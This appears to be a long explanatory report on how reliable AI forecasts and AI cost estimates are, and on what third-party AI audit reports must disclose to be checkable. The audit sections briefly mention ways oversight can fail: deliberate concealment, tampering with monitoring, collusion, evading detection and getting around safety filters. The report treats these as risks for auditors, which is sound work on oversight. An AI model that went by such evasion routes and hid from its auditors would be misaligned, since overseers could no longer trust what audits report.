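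The Forecasting Research Institute also tried to find more informative questions. It brought together 22 people, some of whom gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the rest gave 0.12%. They looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. Choosing these questions makes people say in advance what evidence would count, so they have less room to explain it away later. They may still react differently when the evidence arrives, as biosecurity forecasters seem to have done when AI matched a top team of virologists years earlier than they had expected.

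Settling questions about AI's abilities would still leave some long-term disagreements. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues found that economists disagreed about the distant future mostly because they held different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differed on how soon it would arrive.

### Long-range forecasts outside AI

Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that resolved within months, such as what the interest rate on Spanish government bonds would be. There is much less evidence about how accurate forecasts over decades are, partly because checking them takes decades.

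The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and his colleagues scored political forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, in which specialists and generalists estimated the chances of various events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists were better than generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on the subjects where specialists had no short-range advantage.

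If AI is similar, the experts' better forecasts of benchmarks in 2022 are a small reason to prefer their long-range forecasts too. But the researchers chose subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. AI changes quickly, so it will probably be harder to forecast over long periods.

### Weighting experts by questions with known answers

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to combine expert opinions without waiting for the main question to resolve. In his "classical model", experts also answer test questions whose answers the organisers know, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The model then gives more weight to experts who were well calibrated and gave narrow ranges.

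A well-calibrated expert should see 5% of the true values fall below the lowest percentile, 45% in each of the two middle intervals, and 5% above the highest. In an invented example with ten test questions, expert A has 1, 4, 4 and 1 true values in these intervals, and expert B has 2, 3, 3 and 2. B is overconfident, because four of the ten values fell outside a range that should contain about nine. The mismatch is

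$$2N\sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $s_i$ is the share of values that fell in each interval and $p_i$ is the share that should have. This gives 0.89 for A and 6.22 for B. A standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom) converts these into the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which is 0.83 for A and 0.10 for B. These are the calibration scores.

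The model multiplies each calibration score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Suppose A's information score is 1 and B's is 2:

| | Calibration | Information | Product | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 | 80% |
| Expert B | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 20% |

If A then gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040 and B gives it 70%, the weighted forecast is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%. A simple average would be 45%.

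Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, tested the classical model on 33 studies from outside AI forecasting. They weighted the experts using 80% of the test questions in each study and scored the combined forecast on the rest. On a measure that combined calibration with narrow ranges, the model beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. Its calibration was somewhat worse, though, so its advantage came from giving narrower ranges. Cooke also invented the model, so the test was not fully independent.

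For AGI, the difficulty is choosing test questions. In 2022, questions about scores on MATH and MMLU would have given more weight to people who expected fast technical progress, while questions about hydrogen costs would have given those people less. The tournament's near-zero correlations provide no evidence that either set would identify the people who are right about 2050. Organisers should therefore choose the questions before they see the forecasts, so that they can't pick ones that favour the answer they want.

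### Rewarding predictions of other forecasters

In reciprocal scoring, which doesn't need test questions, organisers pay skilled forecasters for closely predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if forecasters all expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural choice. Organisers can also use the method for questions that will never resolve, such as what would have happened under a different policy.

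In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions that did resolve. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring against the outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring can make people try as hard as ordinary scoring does. It doesn't show that their effort improves forecasts of events decades away, about which even skilled forecasters may know very little.

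Reciprocal scoring also can't correct a mistake that most of the forecasters share. On the tournament's question about Olympiad gold, a superforecaster who believed the chance was 30%, but knew what the others thought, would have scored best by answering about 2%. Under ordinary scoring, 30% would have scored better than 2% once AI won the gold, but for a milestone in 2050 that correction would take decades.

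## How reliable are forecasts and estimates of AI costs?

Forecasts of AI costs should be easier to check than forecasts of distant milestones, because AI companies publish their prices and change them often. But people use the word "cost" for several different amounts, some of which have recently moved in opposite directions. A reader needs to know which amount a forecast is about before judging its reliability.

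### Five different costs

- The final training run is the computing that produced the released model.
- Research and development covers everything else the developer spent to get there, including failed experiments, smaller test models, data and salaries, as well as the final run.
- The price per token is what users pay for each fragment of text (roughly a short word) that the model reads or writes. Companies usually quote it per million tokens.
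- The cost per completed task is what users pay to get one piece of work done.
- The compliance cost is what a company spends to meet a rule.

Suppose a model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 50,000 tokens on a task, so each attempt costs $0.50. A year later, a newer model costs a tenth as much per token but uses twenty times as many tokens because it reasons at length before answering. Each attempt now costs $1.00, twice as much as before.

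Failed attempts cost money too. If a user can spot failures easily and simply tries again with the same chance of success, the average cost is

$$\text{cost per completed task} = \frac{\text{tokens per attempt} \times \text{price per token}}{\text{success rate}}$$

If the old model succeeded 40% of the time and the new one succeeds 80% of the time, both cost $1.25 per completed task. Comparing the same two models therefore supports the claim that AI became ten times cheaper over the past year, that it became twice as expensive, or that its cost did not change.

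Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that token prices had generally fallen, while the cost of running the best models on a benchmark had risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. They mention that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

### Fifty times a year, or ten

The best-known estimate of how fast AI prices are falling comes from Epoch AI. Its researchers chose a benchmark score, such as GPT-4's, and listed the cheapest model that had reached that score at each point in time. They fitted a line to the logarithm of the prices. Across six benchmarks and various scores, the price per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, with a median of 50.

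The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year, according to a line fitted to the data. The cheapest model that good cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024, which implies a fall by a factor of about 27 per year. The fitted line is steeper because it starts above the first actual price and ends below the last one.

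The 900-fold yearly decline seems to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's score on the same questions. That trend uses four prices, the fewest Epoch AI allowed, and covers seven months. The price fell from $7.50 to $0.12, about 63-fold, which is roughly 900-fold at a yearly rate. Most of the fall came from one small model, Microsoft's Phi 4, which cost about an eighteenth as much as the previous cheapest. Without Phi 4, two slightly later models would have taken its place on the list, and a line fitted to the resulting five prices falls only about 150-fold a year. Epoch AI warns that it is less clear the fastest declines will last.

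Gundlach and colleagues, of MIT's FutureTech group, found that costs fell much more slowly, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark, rather than comparing token prices alone, by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price per token. Their main result covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost. When they included every model, the fall was smaller by almost a factor of two.

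They give three reasons for the difference from Epoch AI:

- They count the extra tokens that newer models use.
- Their data run from April 2024 to November 2025 and leave out the market's earliest years, when prices may have fallen unusually fast.
- They have almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

The first reason is convincing for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, but Epoch AI left those models out for this reason. When it checked six trends by total cost instead of token price, the largest difference was between 200 times a year and 400 times a year. Token use can therefore explain only part of the gap.

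The second reason conflicts with Epoch AI's data. When Epoch AI excluded models from before January 2024, the median rate of price decline rose from 50 to 200 times a year. If prices didn't fall fastest in the early years, leaving those years out should not have produced a slower trend. Both findings could be right if prices fell very fast in 2024 and then more slowly in 2025, after Epoch AI's data end.

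The estimated rate of price decline also depends heavily on which range of scores is measured. On the science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest range fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell by a factor of only 1.7. A single rate for "the price of AI" averages over differences of that size.

Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes of the decline. They used models that anyone can download and run, since competition should keep the price of those models close to the cost of the hardware, and then subtracted the fall in hardware prices. This left a roughly threefold decline per year, which they attribute to better algorithms. The cause matters for forecasts because a company can cut its profit margin only until the margin is gone, while algorithms may keep improving for longer.

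### An index that was corrected

Both estimates track the lowest price of reaching a fixed score. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead studied how the average market price changed after adjusting for model quality. A government statistician would need this measure to calculate inflation or productivity.

AI companies rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at a similar price. Statisticians often follow the price of the same product from month to month, which misses this improvement. By that method, AI prices fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026.

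Zhu therefore gave each model a capability score $\theta$, estimated from 64 benchmarks, and fitted

$$\log p = \alpha + \beta\theta + \delta_t$$

Here $p$ is the listed price per token, $\beta$ is how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and $\delta_t$ is how much prices differ in month $t$ at the same capability. Zhu refitted the equation over successive 13-month windows because $\beta$ changed over time. The price at constant capability fell about 40% a year (plausible range 10% to 59%). The average listed price rose about 7% a year, so the whole decline came from better models.

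The result depends heavily on the capability scores. Six of the ten benchmarks that link older models to newer ones showed signs that some models had trained on the questions. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of the models (a correlation of 0.998), but it lowered the estimated annual fall in the price index from 40% to 29%. With another way of handling errors in the scores, removing them lowered the estimate from 59% to 32%. The index changed more than the ranking because it depends on how much better one model is than another, not just on which is better.

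The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The main index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu writes that a rate fitted to such a short period does not support forecasts of later months.

The first version of the study made two stronger claims: that the decline was about 52% a year, and that the price of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models used so many more tokens. Zhu then found that only the August 2026 prices came from live web pages, while those for earlier months came from archived copies. The index fell sharply in August, but the median change was zero among the 203 models with prices in both July and August. The revised version drops August from the main result and withdraws the claim about completed tasks.

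Zhu's finding that AI tasks have stopped getting cheaper rested on thin evidence, and Zhu no longer defends it. Zhu had token counts per task only from July or August 2026 and applied them to every earlier month. The revised version calculates the price per task in three ways. The price more than doubles each year in one, rises by 36% in another, and falls by 38% in the third. The uncertainty range for each estimate includes no change.

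### What the rates would mean for a budget

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. These are falls of 47% and 36% a year, close to Zhu's main estimate. Du also reports that token prices have fallen about 600-fold since 2020. Halving every 1.10 years would produce only a 44-fold fall in six years, so the 600-fold figure must compare different kinds of model or include a period of much faster decline.

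The table applies each rate to a bill of $100. It leaves out any change in how much AI the customer uses.

| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year | $100 after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, median | Cheapest token price at a fixed score, without reasoning models | 50 times | $0.04 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a fixed score | 5 to 10 times | $1 to $4 |
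| Du, economy models | Token price | 1.9 times | $28 |
| Zhu, adjusted for capability | Average token price | 1.7 times | $36 |
| Zhu, same models only | Average token price | 1.1 times | $87 |

None of these rows applies to a customer who always wants the best model. If the cost of running frontier models keeps rising by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, the same $100 becomes $900 to $32,400 after two years. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half the progress on the science questions was associated with this higher spending, so a customer with a fixed budget would have seen scores improve only about half as fast.

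Newer data allow a rough test of Epoch AI's median as a forecast. Extended from January 2025 to July 2026, it implies that the price of a fixed level of performance would fall about 350-fold. Zhu found that the lowest price among models more capable than three-quarters of those available in January 2025 fell by about 57% a year, or 3.5-fold over the period. Zhu also cites a newer Epoch AI study by Emberson and Roodman (2026), who estimate that the same performance has become about thirteen times cheaper each year since 2023. At a steady rate, that would be about 47-fold in 18 months. The two estimates measure somewhat different things and differ by more than a factor of ten, but both are much smaller than 350-fold.

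All of these figures measure prices, which may be far from what companies spend to run their models. A company can sell below cost to win customers and raise its prices later. The data also come from published price lists, and large customers often negotiate discounts. Zhu points out that actual prices fell faster than the index if those discounts grew, and more slowly if they shrank.

### Capability and cost in the same test

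A model's cost per task is hard to interpret without knowing how well it did the work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), reported both when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American models, but the gap was only about two months on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had chosen to report.

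For the cost comparison, CAISI ruled out American models that did much worse than DeepSeek V4 on public benchmarks or cost much more per token, which left only OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

The price lists help explain why the answer varied so much:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
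|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input (from a cache) | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Suppose DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.4 mini each read 100,000 tokens and write 10,000. If all the input is new, DeepSeek V4 costs 21 cents and GPT-5.4 mini costs 12 cents. If the models have already processed all the input and can reuse it, DeepSeek V4 costs 3.6 cents and GPT-5.4 mini costs 5.3 cents. Which model is cheaper therefore depends on how much input the task reuses, even before counting any difference in how many tokens each model uses.

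CAISI's cost comparison has some limits. It covered only tasks that both models solved, which makes it fair for those tasks but leaves out the cost of failed attempts. On a set of difficult cybersecurity problems, each model solved about 32%, so the comparison excluded at least two-thirds of them. CAISI also left out two of its nine benchmarks, one because its method couldn't handle partial scores and the other because of technical problems. It ran DeepSeek V4 on rented chips but calculated the cost from DeepSeek's listed prices, so the figures show what a customer would have paid rather than what CAISI spent.

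Even so, this is better evidence for a buyer than a list of token prices. CAISI doesn't yet publish such evidence regularly. An earlier evaluation found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones on cost as well as performance, but the *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers capability, security and safeguards and has no section on cost.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The cost of a training run is easy to estimate if the developer discloses how many chips it used and for how long. The estimate is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an hourly rental price. In its December 2024 technical report on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, assumed a rental price of $2 an hour, and estimated the cost at $5.576 million.

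When a developer discloses less, outsiders have to work out the chip-hours from the amount of computation:

$$\text{chip-hours} = \frac{C}{3600 \times F \times u}$$

$C$ is the total number of calculations, $F$ is how many a chip can do per second at its peak, and $u$ is the share of that peak the developer achieved. A common rule of thumb is that $C$ is six times the number of active parameters (the adjustable numbers the model uses on a given token) times the number of tokens of training text. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so $C$ is about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$.

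An H800 can do about $10^{15}$ calculations a second at the precision developers commonly use. If each chip ran at 15% to 35% of peak speed and cost $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, the ranges Epoch AI uses for other models, the training run would have cost between $4 million and $18.5 million. DeepSeek's figure is near the bottom of that range, so it is plausible for an efficient training run. The estimate doesn't confirm DeepSeek's account, however, because it relies on DeepSeek's own numbers for the parameters and the amount of text.

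DeepSeek's report stated that its cost figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. Many news reports in January 2025 nevertheless presented the figure as the cost of building the model, and some compared it with the billions of dollars that American companies were spending in total.

DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covers the computing for the final training run and leaves out several other costs. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, and at an illustrative price of $30,000 each, buying them would have cost about $61 million, before buildings, networks or electricity. The figure also excludes salaries and experiments. If the experiments had used nine times as much computing as the final run, a hypothetical ratio, the computing for both would have cost about $56 million. DeepSeek applied its method correctly, but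 it is a mistake to quote the result as the total cost of development.

The narrow figure is still useful as a rough estimate of what one more training run would cost a well-equipped competitor once somebody has worked out how to do it. A government that wants to know how many companies could afford to develop such a model from scratch needs the larger total, which developers seldom publish. Even the narrow figure is becoming harder to estimate because of the gaps Costa found in the data on recent closed models.

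### What the EU AI Act would cost

The cost of a rule is harder to estimate than the cost of a training run, because it depends on what companies would have done without the rule. In April 2021, the European Commission proposed its AI Act, which would place the heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The Commission expected 5% to 15% of all AI systems to be high-risk.

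A study for the European Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS, estimated that complying with the AI Act could raise the cost of a high-risk system by up to about 17%. In July 2021, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often criticises technology regulation, published *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* It drew on the same study but concluded that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%.

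Researchers at CEPS objected that the 17% was a maximum, for a company that did none of the required work already, and that it applied only to high-risk systems. If companies invest €100 in AI, a 17% cost on all of it is €17. If only a tenth of the investment is in high-risk systems, the cost is €1.70, and it is lower still if companies already test their systems and keep records.

The two sides also gave very different cost estimates for a single company. The Center for Data Innovation wrote that a small or medium-sized business with one high-risk system could pay up to €400,000. The Commission expected a supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on a system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to have it checked. Together, these costs come to between 5% and 9% of the system's value.

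Most of this difference comes from the quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products. CEPS had estimated that setting one up from scratch would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. The top of that range plus one year's maintenance comes to about €400,000. A medical device maker probably has such procedures already and would pay only to extend them. A start-up with a single product might have to pay most of the €400,000, while a company with twenty high-risk systems could spread it across them at €20,000 each.

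The Center for Data Innovation therefore had a fair point about some small companies, but its total for Europe was much weaker, because a worst case for one company can't be applied to a whole economy. The CEPS and Commission figures also have problems, because they were forecasts about a draft of the law, and the version passed in 2024 added duties for general-purpose AI models.

In November 2025, when the Commission proposed simplifying the law, it published a narrower estimate. It estimated that extending some of the easier rules for small businesses, including simpler technical documentation, to slightly larger ones would save at least €225 million a year. The main duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply, so the saving is the difference between forecast costs under the old rules and forecast costs under the new ones. Nobody could compare either forecast with what companies had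 spent.

### Evidence from energy technology

Few forecasts of AI costs have been scored against actual costs. The best evidence on cost forecasts in general comes from energy technology, where researchers have records going back decades.

In a 2021 study in the journal *PNAS*, Jing Meng and colleagues compared forecasts by experts with forecasts by simple models. They made the models forecast from various years in the past, using only the data available at the time, and compared the results with actual costs in 2019 for six technologies. One type of model assumed that costs fall at a steady rate over time. The other used Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles:

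$$c = c_0\left(\frac{Q}{Q_0}\right)^{-b}$$

$c$ is the cost per unit, $Q$ is the total number of units produced so far, and $c_0$ and $Q_0$ are their starting values. If $b$ is 0.32, each doubling of $Q$ lowers the cost per unit by about 20%.

Overall, the models did better than the experts. The experts also tended to give narrower ranges, which suggests overconfidence. But for almost every technology, costs fell faster than either the experts or the models predicted.

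The forecasts of hydrogen costs in the 2022 tournament were wrong in the opposite direction: they were too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50, 67% above the superforecasters' figure and more than double the experts'. A reader who lowered these forecasts because experts had previously underestimated how much costs would fall would have made them less accurate.

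Experts' ranges are probably too narrow for AI as well, and an expert who departs from a simple trend should explain why. The choice between the two types of model also matters. If AI prices fall because companies build more chips and serve more users, as Wright's law would suggest, a slowdown in investment would also slow the fall in prices, and a forecast based only on time would miss it.

The size and direction of the errors transfer much less well to AI. A kilogram of hydrogen is the same product in 2022 and 2024, but deciding whether two AI models are equally good depends on benchmarks. Zhu's estimate changed by a quarter or more when six benchmarks were removed. Energy researchers could also compare several technologies over decades, whereas most of the AI price data cover less than four years of one young market.

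Forecasters could start building a track record on AI costs by asking questions that specify in advance what will be measured. "AI will be ten times cheaper by 2028" could be scored as right or wrong depending on which price is used. A better question would name a version of a benchmark, a minimum score and a date, and ask for the lowest price at which a publicly available model that reaches that score can run the whole benchmark on that date, including failed attempts and reasoning tokens.

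## What must an audit report on an AI system disclose before anyone can check it?

Outside audit reports on AI systems need to be as precise as good forecasting questions, because few readers can repeat the tests. Most readers don't have the developer's internal records, and often not the test questions, so they depend on what the auditors disclose.

### Audits, evaluations and system cards

A third-party audit judges an AI system or its developer against stated criteria, while an evaluation only has to measure something. For example, an evaluation might find that an image classifier still labels 91% of a set of photographs correctly after testers add a fixed amount of noise. If the developer has claimed at least 90% accuracy under such noise, an auditor can use the result to judge the claim, but must also check whether there were enough photographs and whether customers get the same version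 of the classifier. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, and add that evidence about one kind of disturbance, such as noise, doesn't support a claim about another, such as fog.

A system card, or model report, is the developer's own account of how it tested a model. It may include outsiders' results, but the developer decides which ones and how much to explain.

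Most published documents are closer to evaluations than to audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had only the access that ordinary users have. These evaluators mainly measured what models could do and seldom looked at how companies managed risk. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use confidential information to verify developers' claims and judge their systems and practices against standards. The boundary between evaluation and audit still seems blurred, because they write that auditing in this sense does not yet exist but also count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at their lowest level.

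Research on auditing is also at an early stage. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents for audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together. They kept 58, of which 65.5% proposed a way of auditing instead of applying an existing one. Their searches ended in November 2024 and covered only publications, so they can't show how many audits companies had commissioned privately.

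Davis and colleagues compare AI with aviation, where such audits need independent auditors, a traceable process that follows a standard, and evidence from the level at which a fault could occur. Tests of an aircraft's parts can't show that the whole aircraft is safe. They cite an earlier finding that over 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. Auditors can therefore mislead readers without making a false statement if they test a model by itself and then draw a conclusion about the product built around it.

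### Twelve things a checker needs

To check an audit, a reader needs much more than a one-sentence public report that the auditors found no evidence that a model can carry out serious cyberattacks. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a general checklist, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed standard for chemical and biological tests. Together with the recommendations of Brundage and colleagues, they cover most of this table.

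| What to disclose | Why a checker needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact system version | Another version may behave differently |
| Claim tested | The tests may have little to do with the conclusion |
| Criteria, and when the auditors set them | Someone could choose the pass mark after seeing the score |
| Access | Auditors who test only the public product can't see what the model does without its safety filters |
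| Time and computing resources | Finding nothing in three days means less than finding nothing in three months |
| Procedures | Prompts, tools and grading all affect the score |
| Raw results | A checker can recalculate averages and uncertainty |
| Deviations from the plan or the usual method | A changed test may be easier or harder than its name suggests |
| Limitations | Readers may assume that the auditors examined everything |
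| Auditors' expertise and interests | A cybersecurity specialist may miss a biological risk, and a paid auditor may hope for more work |
| Review before publication | Someone outside the team may have caught mistakes, or nobody may have looked |
| When the finding expires | The system may have changed since the test |

A model's name is not enough to identify what the auditors tested. Brundage and colleagues point out that the same trained model can behave differently after its developer changes its instructions, loosens a filter or gives it a new tool. Companies also run many models at once, including some that only their own staff use, so a favourable finding about the best-behaved product can be accurate and still give a false impression of the company.

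The timing of the criteria matters because a developer can make most scores look good or bad by choosing the criteria later. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer agrees with an outside body in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. If the model then scores 62%, the developer has to test it further. A developer that set the threshold after seeing the score could choose 65% and present the same result as reassuring.

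Raw results should include at least the number of questions and attempts. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test with 33 questions about biological weapons. If a model got half of 33 questions right, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{33}} \approx 0.17$$

With 1,000 questions, it would be about 3 points. (Both figures treat the questions as a random sample of those the testers could have asked.)

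A list of conditions that would invalidate an audit's finding is more useful than an expiry date, because a developer may leave a system unchanged for months or change it the next day. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The auditors could state that their finding lapses if the developer retrains the model, replaces a component or offers the system for a new use.

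### What developers leave out

STREAM's 28 criteria cover the threat, the design and grading of the test, how testers got the model to do its best, the model's results, a comparison with people, and the interpretation of the results. A developer gets full, half or no credit for each criterion. The information has to be in the model report itself, so human scores published elsewhere don't count unless the developer repeats them there.

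*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. STREAM has 28 criteria, but the comparison counts only 23, probably because some are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading. Of these 23, 16 were each met, fully or partly, by at least one report for at least one test. No report met the other seven. For example, no developer gave a sample question, fully described how it had prompted the model, or said what result would have proved its conclusions wrong.

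The figure of 16 overstates how well any single test was documented. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues chose companies for their unusual openness, so reports from other developers were probably worse. They also scored the companies against STREAM, a standard they had helped to write. To limit bias, two of them scored most tests independently, and the team invited the companies to dispute the results.

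A missing explanation can greatly change how readers interpret a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a format with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which models must pick every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio made its recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out. But OpenAI hadn't warned readers that the easier format might fail to separate two strong models.

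Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and roughly level on the rest. The virology scores are not directly comparable, because the experts took the test in a harder format than Gemini did.

### Twenty reports and no expiry conditions

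Staufer and colleagues covered a wider range of documents, scoring 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025, including reports by developers and by outside bodies such as METR and the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Information disclosed | Reports out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' expertise | 12 |
| Resources, such as access, computing power or time | 7 |
| Peer review or quality checks before publication | 4 |
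| How the evaluators were chosen, their contracts or conflicts of interest | 3 |
| Conditions under which the findings expire | 0 |

Six reports mentioned some form of review, but only four made clear whether it happened before publication. The three reports in the fourth row are less informative than they seem, because they mostly described contracts with people who provided human scores for comparison, not with the main evaluators.

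Outside bodies disclosed only slightly more than developers. On a scale from 0 to 2, the seven outside reports averaged about 1.0 and the 13 developer reports about 0.8. All seven outside reports scored zero for process integrity, which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid. The reports may have been honest, but readers could not use them to check for financial conflicts of interest.

All these scores measure how much a report discloses, not how well the evaluation was done. Evaluators who admitted that nobody had reviewed their work, and explained why, would have received full marks for review. A careful test with a short write-up could score lower than a careless test with a long one. STREAM has the same limit, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. A high score shows only that a report gives readers more evidence to check, and they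 still have to test whether that evidence supports the conclusion.

The newest of the 20 reports dates from February 2025, so the counts may not describe current practice. A scale of two or three grades is also a crude measure of how much a report discloses.

Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that longer reports take time evaluators could have spent on testing. But McCaslin and colleagues argue that developers can meet many of their criteria in a few sentences, since they only have to describe work already done. This is convincing for details such as the number of questions or the model version, but less convincing for an expiry condition, because someone then has to watch the system for changes.

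### How much assurance an audit can give

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can give.

| Level | Access and evidence | Example of a conclusion it permits | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, a few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents; company statements taken largely on trust | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
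| AAL-2, at least several months | Some access to the model's internals; samples of training records; staff interviews; repeats of some of the company's own tests | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its release rules for this product | Problems in areas the auditors didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, several years | Full access to models, staff and decisions; continuous monitoring; detailed records of computing use | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
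| AAL-4, continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it has been trying to cheat | Completely new ways of evading detection |

The level describes confidence in the audit's conclusion, not the safety of the system. An AAL-3 audit could find, with high confidence, that a company's safeguards are very poor.

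The main change from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is that auditors stop relying mostly on what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they also check that the model they tested is the one customers use. An AAL-1 report stating that the company has no secret training runs would only repeat the company's assurance. At AAL-3, auditors could check whether the company's known training runs account for its total computing use.

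Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for the most capable AI systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, but thought that if major investment began soon, AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. They estimate that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million a year, but describe these figures as highly uncertain.

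The levels would stop people from treating a three-week test as a full inspection. But they grade access and effort, and nobody has measured how often conclusions at each level are wrong, so an AAL-2 audit should be more reliable than an AAL-1 audit by an unknown amount. A report also needs to give the details behind its level, because AAL-1 alone covers anything from a few weeks of work to a few months. Some of the proposal's authors work for organisations that test AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, which could gain work if companies adopted the levels.

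### When details have to stay secret

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this information. Details of a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and published test questions can end up in the training data of later models. Descriptions of safety filters can help people get around them. Brundage and colleagues compare the problem with arms control, where the information that would convince the other side is often what a country most needs to protect. But a company can also use secrecy to hide an embarrassing result, and an outside reader can't easily tell which reason applies.

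One remedy is to redact a report so that readers can still tell what kind of material is missing. McCaslin and colleagues give a model example using a sample question about modifying a pathogen. They black out the pathogen and the method but leave the rest of the question, and note that the answer has four hidden steps totaling about 600 words. They also state how difficult the question is compared with the rest of the test. Readers learn that the test requires a long procedure rather than a single fact, without learning the procedure.

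Brundage and colleagues propose different versions of an audit report for different readers. The company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report. Other employees and government bodies could get a lightly redacted one. The public would get a summary of the scope, assurance level and conclusions, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. An arbitrator could settle disputes over what to remove.

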